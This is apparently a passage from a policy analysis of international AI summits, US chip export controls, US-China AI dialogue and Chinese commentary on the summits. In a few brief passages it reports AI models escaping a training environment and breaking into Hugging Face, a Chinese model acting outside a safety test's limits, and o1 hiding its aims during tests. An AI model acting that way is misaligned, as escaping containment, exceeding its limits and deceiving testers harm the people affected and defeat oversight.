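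The New Delhi Declaration is non-binding and has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Under most of them, the signatories took note of a voluntary project. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) lists a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources, a collection of AI uses that other countries can copy, a shared store of technical tools for trusted AI, and a network of scientific institutions.

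On security, the governments said that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the value of voluntary, industry-led measures (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). Companies separately promised to publish anonymous data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. At Seoul, companies had promised to say when a model would be too dangerous to release. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this "made it to the official outcome" (interview in Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

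Reports of how many endorsed the declaration differ only because of their dates. When India released the text on 21 February, it had 88 endorsements, which India's technology minister broke down as 86 countries and two international organisations (Deccan Chronicle, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) names the United States, China and Britain among these 88. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91 (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026), or 89 countries and two organisations.

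The United States returned without changing its position on global governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight in his speech at the summit, Nolan reported. He urged countries to build their "sovereign AI" on American technology. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) also praised sovereign AI, but as a way for developing countries to escape the "algorithm hegemony of Silicon Valley". Both positions fit the declaration's respect for national sovereignty.

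Britain's return is harder to reconcile with its stated reasons for refusing in Paris. It had wanted more clarity on global governance and a more serious treatment of national security, and the New Delhi text offered no more of either. Perhaps ministers decided that a second refusal would do more harm than good, particularly with India as host. They may also have preferred not to stand apart from Washington, despite what Downing Street said in 2025. Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits, though two summits are too few to establish a pattern.

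### Why more governments could sign

| Text | Countries | Severe risks from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | Warning of catastrophic harm, no promise by governments to test |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 | Plans for risk thresholds and shared testing guidelines |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | Praise for the earlier summits, nothing on thresholds |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 89 | Further study of security, voluntary measures by industry |

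The simplest explanation for these numbers is that governments sign a declaration more readily when it requires less of them. Only a few countries build frontier models, and a plan to test those models requires these countries to accept some scrutiny and all others to trust the testers. Nearly every government wants better skills, cheaper access and economic growth, and a declaration about those subjects also gives countries without frontier developers a reason to care.

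But the hosts also changed the guest lists. Britain invited fewer than thirty countries to Bletchley, while participants came to Paris from more than a hundred, so some of the growth in signatures comes from the fact that more countries attended. Seoul is the better test because its guest list was much the same as Bletchley's, and China, Brazil and Ireland stopped signing when the text became more specific.

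The Paris hosts added sustainability, gender equality, market concentration and work at the United Nations, which gave the Trump administration more to dislike than a narrow text on dangerous models might have done. The Indian hosts kept the wide range of subjects but attached voluntary projects to them and accepted language on industry-led measures that fitted American preferences. China and the United States signed together again only once the text was both broad and undemanding.

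The Paris and New Delhi declarations moved away from frontier testing, while the institute network continued it without admitting China. China was fully included in the summits at about the time they stopped doing the work from which it had been excluded. This timing matters for the layered version of the containment reading, but it need not have been planned. France and India wanted summits about investment and development, and Washington had lost interest in safety as a theme.

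### Acceptance, low cost or different hosts

China's two signatures could show that it accepted the agenda, that signing required little of it, or that France and India treated it differently from Britain and the United States.

Beijing's acceptance of the Paris agenda explains its signature fairly well. The agenda covered open models, development and a role for the United Nations, much of which China had been asking for since 2023. The signature is very little evidence of whether China would accept rules on frontier AI written by the leading countries, because the text contained none. Critics who cite Paris as proof that China has embraced AI safety and that America has abandoned it are reading too much into both decisions.

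The best explanation for the New Delhi signatures is that signing required little of any country. The United States signed the declaration in the same week that its representative rejected global oversight, so a signature is poor evidence of any country's intentions, including China's. But this doesn't fully explain China's conduct in Paris, where it could have signed with a vice minister in attendance and Xi chose to send a member of the Politburo.

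Some of that is probably due to the hosts. France gave Zhang a meeting with the president and a place among the leaders, and made the launch of China's association an official summit event. India had a Chinese expert in a working group. In Paris, China seems to have sat with the leaders on the same terms as Japan or Singapore, which is evidence against the layered version. That evidence would be stronger if the leaders in Paris had been arranging tests of frontier models, as they were at Bletchley.

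But France and India were not offering China an alternative to the Western arrangements. France was already part of the testing agreement and the institute network. Nolan reported that India, on the sidelines of its own summit, joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure chip supply chains and counter Chinese AI efforts. Its members already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel.

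## Chip controls and direct US-China talks in the same years

Britain invited China to Bletchley, but the United States imposed the chip controls. It tightened them two weeks before that summit and again three days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026. In the years between, it also partly relaxed them and opened its own talks with China about the dangers of AI.

| Date | Chip rules and access to AI | Summits and talks |
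|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | US tightens limits on advanced chips and chip-making equipment | |
| 1–2 November 2023 | | Bletchley summit |
| 14 May 2024 | | First official US-China talks on AI, Geneva |
| 21–22 May 2024 | | Seoul summit |
| January 2025 | US issues the much broader AI Diffusion Rule | |
| February 2025 | | Paris summit |
| May 2025 | US says it will not enforce some of the new requirements | |
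| January 2026 | US offers case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 chip | |
| February 2026 | | New Delhi summit |
| 13–15 May 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI |
| 31 May 2026 | US reminds sellers that Chinese-owned companies abroad need licences | |
| June 2026 | G7 discusses "trusted partner" access to American models | |
| September 2026 | | First round of the dialogue; agreement on a channel for AI incidents |
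| 16 November 2026 | US restricts remote access to advanced chips | |
| 19 November 2026 | | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

### The rule of 17 October 2023

The US Commerce Department first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it closed several loopholes in that rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains. The department stopped counting the speed of a chip's connections to other chips, so slowing those connections no longer made a powerful chip exportable. It also added a limit on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size. Sellers had to notify the government before exporting certain chips just below the limits, and chips for consumer products were exempt.

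The department also required a licence for sales of controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was located. It restricted more kinds of chip-making equipment and put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List. The listings applied at once, but the chip rule was due to take effect on 16 November, two weeks after Bletchley.

Washington gave mainly military reasons for the chip controls. The Commerce Department argued that advanced AI could speed up military planning and logistics and help with electronic warfare. It added that AI could support surveillance that violates human rights. Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the controls kept a "clear focus on military applications". She has also said that they are not meant to impair China's economic growth, according to the Associated Press' *China protests Biden's 'improper' new chip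 controls* (2023). The department's announcement did not mention the dangers that Sunak's summit was about, such as people losing control of AI or using it to make pathogens, so Washington evidently did not need AI safety to justify restricting chips.

China's Commerce Ministry called the controls "improper" and urged Washington to lift them. It said they broke international trade rules and threatened supply chains, and it promised "all necessary measures" in response without naming any. A ministry spokesperson quoted by China Daily accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far. Raimondo and her Chinese counterparts had agreed in August to exchange information about export controls, but a senior American official told the Associated Press that Washington had not discussed the terms of the new rule with Beijing. China still sent Wu to Bletchley, where he apparently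 alluded to the controls only in his line about equal rights.

### Broader rules, then licensed sales

In January 2025, days before Trump took office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg said the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving the best American models and large clusters of chips to those who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". The rule came closer than the 2023 rule to making safety a condition of access, but its conditions probably had more to do with preventing the theft of chips and models than with the risks discussed at Bletchley. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce some of the new requirements.

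On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but no longer the company's best. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a new licensing policy in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Officials had until then presumed that they would refuse a licence for such chips, but they would now judge each application on its merits if the seller could show that there were enough chips for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own users, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips.

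The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of the shipments to customers in the United States. The rule restricts who receives the chips and what they do with them, which is all a purely military control would need to do. The ratio also limits how much computing power China can buy relative to America. The bureau wrote that American policy recognises "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". Although the rule loosened the controls, this statement is strong official support for the claim that they serve to keep China behind.

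Very few of these chips have reached China. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September Chinese customs was still blocking the shipments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to build up its own chip industry.

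Yet in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests when he visited Washington that month. Xi may want better chips than the H200, or may want Washington to give up the controls in principle while Chinese companies learn to do without American chips. Either way, American rules alone no longer explain why Chinese companies lack H200s.

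Meanwhile, the Commerce Department issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that its 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese-owned companies abroad, the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported. The guidance responded to concern that Chinese AI companies might have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips without a licence, according to Quartz (2026).

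The rule of 16 November dealt with companies that rent computing power instead of buying chips, a problem on which the department had asked for comments in 2023. Tang (2026) explained in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face further licensing requirements, because Washington sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

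At the start of December 2026, the H200 is still the most advanced American AI chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence, and Washington is making it harder for them to rent anything better. Congress may tighten the controls further. The House has passed a bill to extend them to remote access, and some senators want Congress to review licences for sales to China.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

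Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, the same month as the Bletchley summit, and agreed that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI systems. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The American delegation included officials from the Commerce Department, and the Chinese one included officials from the science ministry, which had sent Wu to Bletchley.

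The White House (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese readout, translated by Geopolitechs, said China took a "stern stance" on American restrictions and argued that the United Nations should lead on AI governance. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) noted that the meeting produced no decisions and no joint statement. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, doubted that the two governments could fully separate AI from the rest of their relationship.

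Xiao Qian (2026), a deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that no official dialogue on AI followed for more than two years. Both countries sent delegations to the Paris and New Delhi summits during that time, so they still had a place to meet while direct talks had lapsed.

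Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two countries would also "set up a protocol" to keep AI models out of the hands of non-state groups, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. But the two governments signed nothing on AI, and the US trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up. The summit also created a joint Board of Trade to negotiate over "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out advanced chips, AI and export controls, according to another Council analysis.

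Both sides had more reason to want the dialogue by the time it began. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) recounted that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI models escaped from their training environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roytburg reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models for defense, but the models' safeguards blocked this. The team used an open Chinese model instead. Later in the summer a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also acted outside the limits of a safety test.

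The first round took place in September, during trade talks in New York between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. During Xi's state visit that week, the two governments agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round took place or the channel is working yet.

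Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi spoke in more general terms, calling for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips and export controls remained in dispute.

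These results are modest, but the incident channel would be more practical than anything the two countries signed together at Bletchley or New Delhi. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's power grid, the victim would need to know quickly whether it was an attack or an accident. The Americans proposed notification themselves, which is hard to explain if they only wanted China present for show. But an incident channel does not involve sharing models or testing methods, so it is also the kind of cooperation to expect between rivals who want to avoid a war.

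One department in Washington now works on both the chip controls and the talks with China. Bessent led the September talks, and his department and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Bessent sees no conflict between the two policies. After Shenzhen he said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Xiao had asked in August that the governments avoid new technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, but Washington issued its rule three days before the leaders met.

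### Trusted partners

Chip controls limit what Chinese companies can build. In June 2026, G7 leaders meeting in France discussed who should be able to use leading American models. The idea was to give "trusted partners" access, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026). On the day the summit ended, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said Beijing was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join.

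"Trusted partners" resembles the British phrase "like-minded countries", and it is hard to imagine China qualifying. But the leaders only discussed limiting access, so this is much weaker evidence of containment than the chip controls. If they were worried about models that can break into computer systems, they had a reason to limit access even if they did not want to slow China's AI industry. Such a limit would also affect many other countries. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is not a neutral observer, since it is a founding member of China's new organisation, but its warning shows that China is not alone in this suspicion.

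### An American rule and a British invitation

The United States imposed the chip controls and Britain invited China to Bletchley, so the two decisions are evidence about different governments. Treating them as parts of a single Western plan would require evidence that the two governments worked it out together.

Britain's exclusion of Huawei limited what a Chinese company could sell in Britain, whereas the American rules limited what Chinese companies could buy anywhere. Britain may also have restricted its own exports of chip technology to China in 2023, but any such limits would probably have mattered less than the American ones, because the AI chips at issue came mainly from American companies. The American licence requirement also applied worldwide, so it covered a Chinese company's London subsidiary regardless of the British government's view.

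There is no direct public evidence that Britain and the United States coordinated the chip rule with the invitation. When Raimondo announced the rule, she said the United States would act "in concert with our allies" against threats to national security, but she was speaking generally and did not name Britain or the summit. The timing doesn't suggest a joint plan either. Cleverly had confirmed the invitation four weeks earlier, and the United States was updating a rule it had issued a year before. The new rule also gave China a reason to stay away from a summit for which Sunak had already taken political risks at home. If Britain had had a say in the date, it would presumably have asked for a later one. The two governments may have consulted privately, but the American rule seems to have made the British policy harder to carry out in October 2023.

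The two policies were still compatible, since a government can want both to slow a rival's AI and to discuss AI's dangers with that rival. Bill Drexel, the think-tank analyst, suggested to Henshall that the controls might make China more cooperative. If Chinese leaders believed they could not keep up, they might favour strict international safety rules that would slow the Americans down. This was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it depended on China falling behind. By the summer of 2026, Xiao wrote, Kimi K3 had shocked Silicon Valley by coming so close to the leading American models. The controls also prompted Chinese protests, at Geneva and elsewhere, so they probably made safety talks harder.

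British and American policy on chips has since moved closer together. Britain belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led chip alliance, which is direct evidence of cooperation but not of what the two governments planned in 2023. Membership of the inner group on safety does not protect a country from American chip rules. Singapore belongs to both the testing agreement and the institute network, yet it is one of the five countries Washington singled out in November 2026.

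## How Chinese officials, media and scholars read the invitations

Chinese commentators mostly took the invitation to Bletchley as proof that nobody can govern AI without China. They objected to the limits on China's access far more than they questioned why Britain had invited it. The fullest Chinese account of an inner group that excludes China is a Tsinghua University brief from November 2024, which does not mention China's attendance at the summits.

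Most of the commentary from 2023 appeared in two state-run newspapers. China Daily publishes in English, largely for foreigners. Global Times belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and has separate English and Chinese editions. An ambassador, several academics and a scientist who was at Bletchley also gave their views. Ministries said very little in public about the sessions China had missed.

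### From September to November 2023

China Daily attacked the plan for a limited invitation before Britain had confirmed any invitation. Its unsigned editorial of 17 September, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), responded to reports that China would attend only "in some capacity". It blamed the restriction on objections from Washington and called it "ludicrous" for a Chinese delegation to wait while like-minded governments took the decisions. It argued that the summit would just help Washington enforce its own rules on AI unless Britain admitted China as a full participant.

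This was already the layered version of the containment reading, six weeks before the summit, but the editorial named no American official who had objected. It also hinted that the arrest of a parliamentary researcher had been timed to spoil Sunak's meeting with China's premier, although police had made the arrest months earlier. The next day, the Chinese edition of Global Times offered slightly better evidence of allied resistance. Chen Jiacun and Zhao Yusha (2023), in *英媒炒作“限制中方参加AI峰会”,专家:中方如果缺席,英方得不偿失*, cited a Nikkei Asian Review report that Japan had told Britain it did not support inviting China. They added that some people had proposed separate sessions for different groups of countries.

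China Daily's tone was quite different by 31 October, when Zhang (2023) wrote in a column, *AI summit not a tool to dictate high-tech rules*, that Britain "cannot be faulted" for inviting China, and mocked Iain Duncan Smith for opposing the invitation. Zhang shared the concern in the September editorial that a few countries would dictate the rules, but considered China's presence a safeguard against this.

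Britain still planned a second day without China, so it had not met the editorial's demand. The main change was that Beijing had accepted the invitation. The columnist may simply have disagreed with the editorial writer, but one would also expect a state newspaper to change its position once its government has decided to attend.

On the morning of the summit, Global Times' *Do not interpret China's participation in global AI safety summit narrowly* (2023) supported taking part but criticized the hosts. The editorial said that a "global" summit without China would have been "ironic", and that Britain had come close to holding one. It said China was going because the discussion was necessary, regardless of "any subjective calculations", but did not explain whose calculations it meant or what they were. Notably, the Chinese party newspaper also reported that President Biden's top science adviser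 had called the invitation a "terrific idea". This is hard to reconcile with China Daily's claim that Washington objected, although one adviser's view does not settle what the rest of the administration thought.

After China signed the Bletchley Declaration, China Daily dropped its complaint about partial access. *China's AI initiative serves common good* (6 November 2023) quoted Elon Musk as telling Sunak that a summit without China would be pointless. It criticised Western politicians who had tried to bias the discussion beforehand, but did not mention the testing session held without China. By the standard of the newspaper's September editorial, that session made the summit a tool of Washington.

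The most official response came from China's ambassador in London, in an article for The Times of 11 November, *We will work with global community on AI* (Zheng, 2023). Zheng counted China among the leading players at Bletchley and set out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative point by point. The ambassador repeated Beijing's opposition to "exclusive groups" but did not accuse Britain of forming one, and ended by offering to work with other countries, "including the UK". This restraint is only weak evidence that Beijing was satisfied, because an ambassador writing in the host country's press ten days after a successful summit has little reason to complain.

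### China as a country nobody can leave out

The most common argument was that Britain had no sensible alternative to inviting China. In the Chinese edition of Global Times, Xiang Ligang (2023, *绕开中国,何称“全球”人工智能峰会*) asked how a summit that bypassed China could be called global. Xiang, who chairs the Information Consumption Alliance, an industry group, found Britain's wavering petty and tiring to watch, but said China would not hold it against the British. He said the United States had the advantage in computing power, algorithms and large models, and China in collecting and moving data and applying AI.

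Other writers cited statistics on China's AI output. Zhang cited a Stanford report that nine of the ten institutions publishing the most AI papers were Chinese, and China Daily cited 29,863 Chinese patent applications in a year, more than 40% of the world's total. Zhao (2023), in the English edition of Global Times, repeated an estimate that China had 130 large language models, also about 40% of the world's total. These figures are a good argument for including China in any general discussion of AI. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI, because they measure how much Chinese institutions produced rather than how capable their best models were.

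On this argument, Britain deserves little credit for inviting China, since it was only recognising a fact. Some Chinese academics also thought Britain had selfish reasons for holding the summit. Cui Hongjian, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, told Chen and Zhao that Britain had lost standing since Brexit and was hosting such events to stay visible. Shen Yi of Fudan University told Zhao that Sunak saw the summit as a way to raise Britain's status, although the country lagged far behind China and the United States in AI. Chatham House described much the same British ambition, so a person can believe Britain had this motive without suspecting containment.

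Cui went further and warned that China might find it hard to take any British policy signal seriously because Britain kept changing direction. Of the remarks made that autumn, this one bears most directly on how much the invitation could reassure Beijing. But Cui spoke on 17 September, two days before Britain confirmed the invitation, in response to the report that Britain might limit China to one day. Zhang Xiaoya (2023) reported the confirmation for the Global Times website in *英媒:英国已邀请中国参加11月全球人工智能安全峰会*. She reused some of Cui's criticism but left out this warning, and gave Cleverly's reasons for inviting China without comment.

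### Partial access and the "small circle"

Complaints about the second day did appear during the summit, in a mostly favourable Global Times article, *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023). The article began by welcoming the declaration. Li Zonghui, a specialist in AI law at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, told the newspaper that people tracing the origin of AI governance would think of the declaration first. He thought China could speak for developing countries and offer an alternative to Western regulation.

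The article later turned to Oliver Dowden's remark that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. Qin An, who works on counter-terrorism and cyber security at the China Society of Police Law, told Global Times that the like-minded countries were following an American strategy of forming a "small circle" of core allies against China. His comment is the clearest statement of the layered version from the summit itself. Qin was right that there was a smaller group and that Britain had planned it without China, but he offered no evidence that the Americans had asked for it or that its members aimed to act against China.

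The same article said unnamed analysts had noticed Western countries trying to "entice" China into cooperating in some areas while cracking down on it in others. The article called this approach hypocritical and predicted that it would backfire.

Readers of Chinese could find a much milder account that day. *首个全球性AI声明*, a report by the Shanghai state-owned news site The Paper that the Global Times website (Huanqiu) republished, called the summit a diplomatic success for Sunak and repeated British descriptions of a rare show of global unity. Several paragraphs contrasted British worries about human extinction with the American vice president's emphasis on present harms. The last sentence said that a small group of political leaders and technology executives would discuss concrete measures on the second day, but the report did not mention that China would not be part of that group.

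In these few articles, the sharpest accusations, the "US-led club" and the "small circle", appeared in English. The Chinese-language pieces scorned British indecision but said less about a Western plan. The sample is too small to show how the Chinese press as a whole covered Bletchley, but it gives no sign that the press kept a more suspicious account for domestic readers.

### Useful but too narrow

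Zeng Yi (Yi Zeng in the British documents) knew the Bletchley summit better than the newspapers' other experts because he had chaired a roundtable there. He said in the Chinese edition of Global Times that the next summit would be better if 40 or more countries attended (Cui Jinyue and Chen Zishuai, *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?*, 11 November 2023). He had made the same point when summing up his roundtable. He said that inclusive cooperation required the courage to listen to more voices and the breadth of mind to accept differences.

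Zeng told the newspaper that Bletchley had not been a meeting for the West alone, but that only the United Nations was really suited to the broadest and most inclusive governance. He objected that many countries were missing from the whole summit, and did not mention China's absence from part of it. A forum can be unrepresentative without anyone intending to hold China back, so his view lends the containment reading little support.

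Zeng's preference for the United Nations matches Beijing's policy. Because he works at a state academy and sits on a national committee on AI governance, it is hard to separate his own opinion from the official one. He took the same position in November 2025, when he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report by about 40 experts that proposed managing frontier AI risks through a UN-centred framework, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Zeng seems to accept much of the Western account of the dangers but disagree about where governments should deal with them.

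In the same newspaper article, Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing was more worried about power. He wanted international rules to deal with AI platforms that Western countries controlled or had "captured", and with how the profits were distributed. But he described an imbalance in the industry and did not accuse the summit's hosts of creating it.

In *Can't leave China out of AI*, the academics Li and Li (2024) tried to explain why China was missing from the agreement at Seoul to build a network of safety institutes. They wrote that China was not indifferent to AI safety, but they thought it wanted to distance itself from "Global West-centric" attempts to set norms while the rules were still taking shape. They cited no official for this, and China had not been at the leaders' session that made the agreement. They ended by writing that China "must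 not be excluded" from setting global norms.

Li Xuan and Li Xing, who teach in Zhejiang and Guangdong, wrote their article for a think tank backed by China Daily, with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. They say both that China chose to stay away and that others should not exclude it, which is odd. Perhaps they meant that China wanted to help write the rules and would refuse to join a body whose rules others had written. That position is coherent and fits the idea of *huayuquan*, or discourse power. It also makes China's absence sound more dignified than saying it was not invited.

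### Cooperation despite rivalry

Concordia AI, one of the Chinese participants at Bletchley, took the declaration largely at face value, writing in its newsletter that China's signature and active participation showed an "appetite in China to engage globally on AI issues". Coverage in Hong Kong was also hopeful. In the South China Morning Post article *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, Sim reported that the declaration was the first international agreement China and the US had both signed since a 2018 deal on Arctic fishing. One foreign policy expert thought AI and climate change might become "new ballast stones" that steadied the relationship.

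Chinese scientists were already working with Western ones on AI risks. Concordia AI described an article by 24 experts, published shortly before the summit, which warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. The four Chinese experts were the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, and Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, who belonged to an expert committee on AI governance under the science ministry. Yao and Zhang had also helped convene a meeting in England where Chinese and Western scientists called on governments to register powerful models and require outside audits. All four helped write warnings about AI, so they evidently did not regard AI safety as a Western trick. Their work doesn't show what they thought of the invitation, or of being kept out of a session on testing.

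Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, supported safety work but was suspicious of the United States. On 10 February 2025, during the Paris summit, she spoke on a panel with Yoshua Bengio at an event hosted by the Tony Blair Institute. *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an account by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reports that she described two levels of Chinese concern about AI: harm from present uses and risk from more advanced systems in future. She then added geopolitical interference as a third, because it stopped the two countries from combining American strength in frontier research with China's strength in applying AI.

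In this account, American restrictions endanger AI safety. The claim that AI safety is a disguise for restrictions is a different complaint about the same American conduct. Fu said that "some major countries" were trying to shut down platforms for collaboration, but she did not say they were using the summits to do it. She cited Bletchley without mentioning its second day. In an article based on the event, published later that month, she wrote that leading Chinese scientists broadly agreed with their foreign colleagues about AI safety. She no longer held government office, so she could be franker than a serving official, but she was presenting a Chinese safety body to foreigners and had reason to stress cooperation.

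Although Beijing signed the Paris statement, the Chinese organisation Concordia AI was disappointed with the summit. It welcomed the rank of the Chinese delegate but thought the summit had failed to produce concrete safety measures like those from Bletchley and Seoul. On safety, it preferred the results of those two summits, even though they had kept China out of some sessions and Paris had seated China's delegate with the leaders.

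### The Tsinghua brief of November 2024

*人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (Gao Longxu, 2024) previews the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes, in San Francisco. It belongs to a series from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy that follows foreign research on AI and international security. The reviewers included Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, who later argued for safety cooperation with Washington. The brief does not state government policy.

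Most of it treats the network's work as serious and useful. Gao wrote that frontier models could help people develop biological or chemical weapons, and noted that in tests, OpenAI's o1 had appeared to follow human intentions while hiding its real aims. He thought red-teaming should be compulsory before a model goes into use. He expected the meeting to bring national safety policies closer together and keep countries from duplicating one another's work.

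He then predicted two harmful effects. First, the meeting would strengthen a trend towards rival camps. Western countries, with the G7 at their core, had already formed a preliminary framework for cooperation at Bletchley and Seoul. They might now use common standards, shared laboratories and information exchanges to build a fairly exclusive technical network, and so keep their dominance in core technologies.

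Gao expected this to work through a "core circle" and an "outer circle". Technology and sensitive information would move more freely among core countries, while those outside would face stricter checks and limits on access. His example was a system that sorted AI models by risk and set different safety and transparency requirements for each level. Western countries could comply and gain a reputation for strict regulation. Other countries would face more cumbersome procedures to develop or use frontier AI, and would eventually have to choose between accepting the alliance's rules and developing AI on their own.

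This contains nearly all of the layered version of the containment reading, including an account of how safety rules could hold a country back. But Gao gave little evidence for it. He cited no source for the claim that Bletchley and Seoul had produced a G7-centred framework, and his only source for the passage on circles is an academic article about European regulation. He also hedged nearly every step with "may" or "is likely to".

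The network has stayed small, as Gao predicted, but its members include Kenya and Singapore, and it has not introduced the compulsory rules or graded access he expected. The closest thing to his outer circle is the G7's discussion of "trusted partners" in June 2026, which took place outside the network.

The other harmful effect was what Gao called governance "involution" (*neijuan*), a popular Chinese term for ever more intense effort that achieves little. Governments would compete for *huayuquan* by holding overlapping summits and issuing symbolic declarations that nobody enforced. He did not single out Western governments, and the criticism could apply equally to China's own conferences and initiatives. This warning is also in some tension with his other one, because a summit that produces only symbolic statements cannot do much to shut anyone out of a technology.

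Gao wrote about "non-Western countries" without discussing China's own position, and did not mention that China had gone to Bletchley or signed its declaration. His argument that Bletchley was the start of an exclusive Western framework therefore leaves unexplained why the hosts let China in for the first day and why China agreed to the main text.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later Chinese research is more about chips, alliances and the United Nations than summit attendance. Yao (2026) led the team that wrote *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* at a Fudan University centre supported by the Shanghai city government. The team wrote that Western governments had played down safety, and that the Paris and New Delhi summits had moved towards innovation and investment. They thought the renaming of the British and American safety institutes reflected a turn from guardrails for AI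 towards technical standards and international competition.

The Fudan team described American policy as moving towards "institutionalized and alliance-based containment". They wrote that Washington had once wanted only to stay ahead of China but now wanted an "absolute capability gap". As evidence they cited export controls, supply chains that avoid China, and military research with Australia and Britain. But they called the first International AI Safety Report a "landmark", and described technical work on testing and incident reporting as a politically easier way to start cooperating on safety.

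Gao wrote in 2024 that common safety standards might become the means of exclusion. By 2026, the Fudan team saw containment operating mostly through hardware and alliances, and safety as one of the subjects on which rivals might still agree. They may differ because the authors have different interests, or because Washington turned away from AI safety between 2024 and 2026.

The Fudan report also recommends that governments try out rules on a small scale and gradually form a stable "core governance circle" whose practices others would adopt. This sounds like Gao's inner group. The report adds that both China and the United States want to spread their domestic rules abroad and draw other countries into their own systems. So at least some Chinese scholars do not object to a leading group as such, and are presumably concerned about who belongs to it.

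Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, was more neutral about the summits. In an article for CGAIG's *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), a journal from the same Fudan centre, Li listed the British, South Korean, French and Indian summits as attempts to build new international platforms, alongside China's own conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI, Li's institute has close ties to China's national security authorities, so Li might have been more suspicious if hostility to the summits were the standard view there. Still, a short passage in a survey article is weak evidence of what the institute tells the government.

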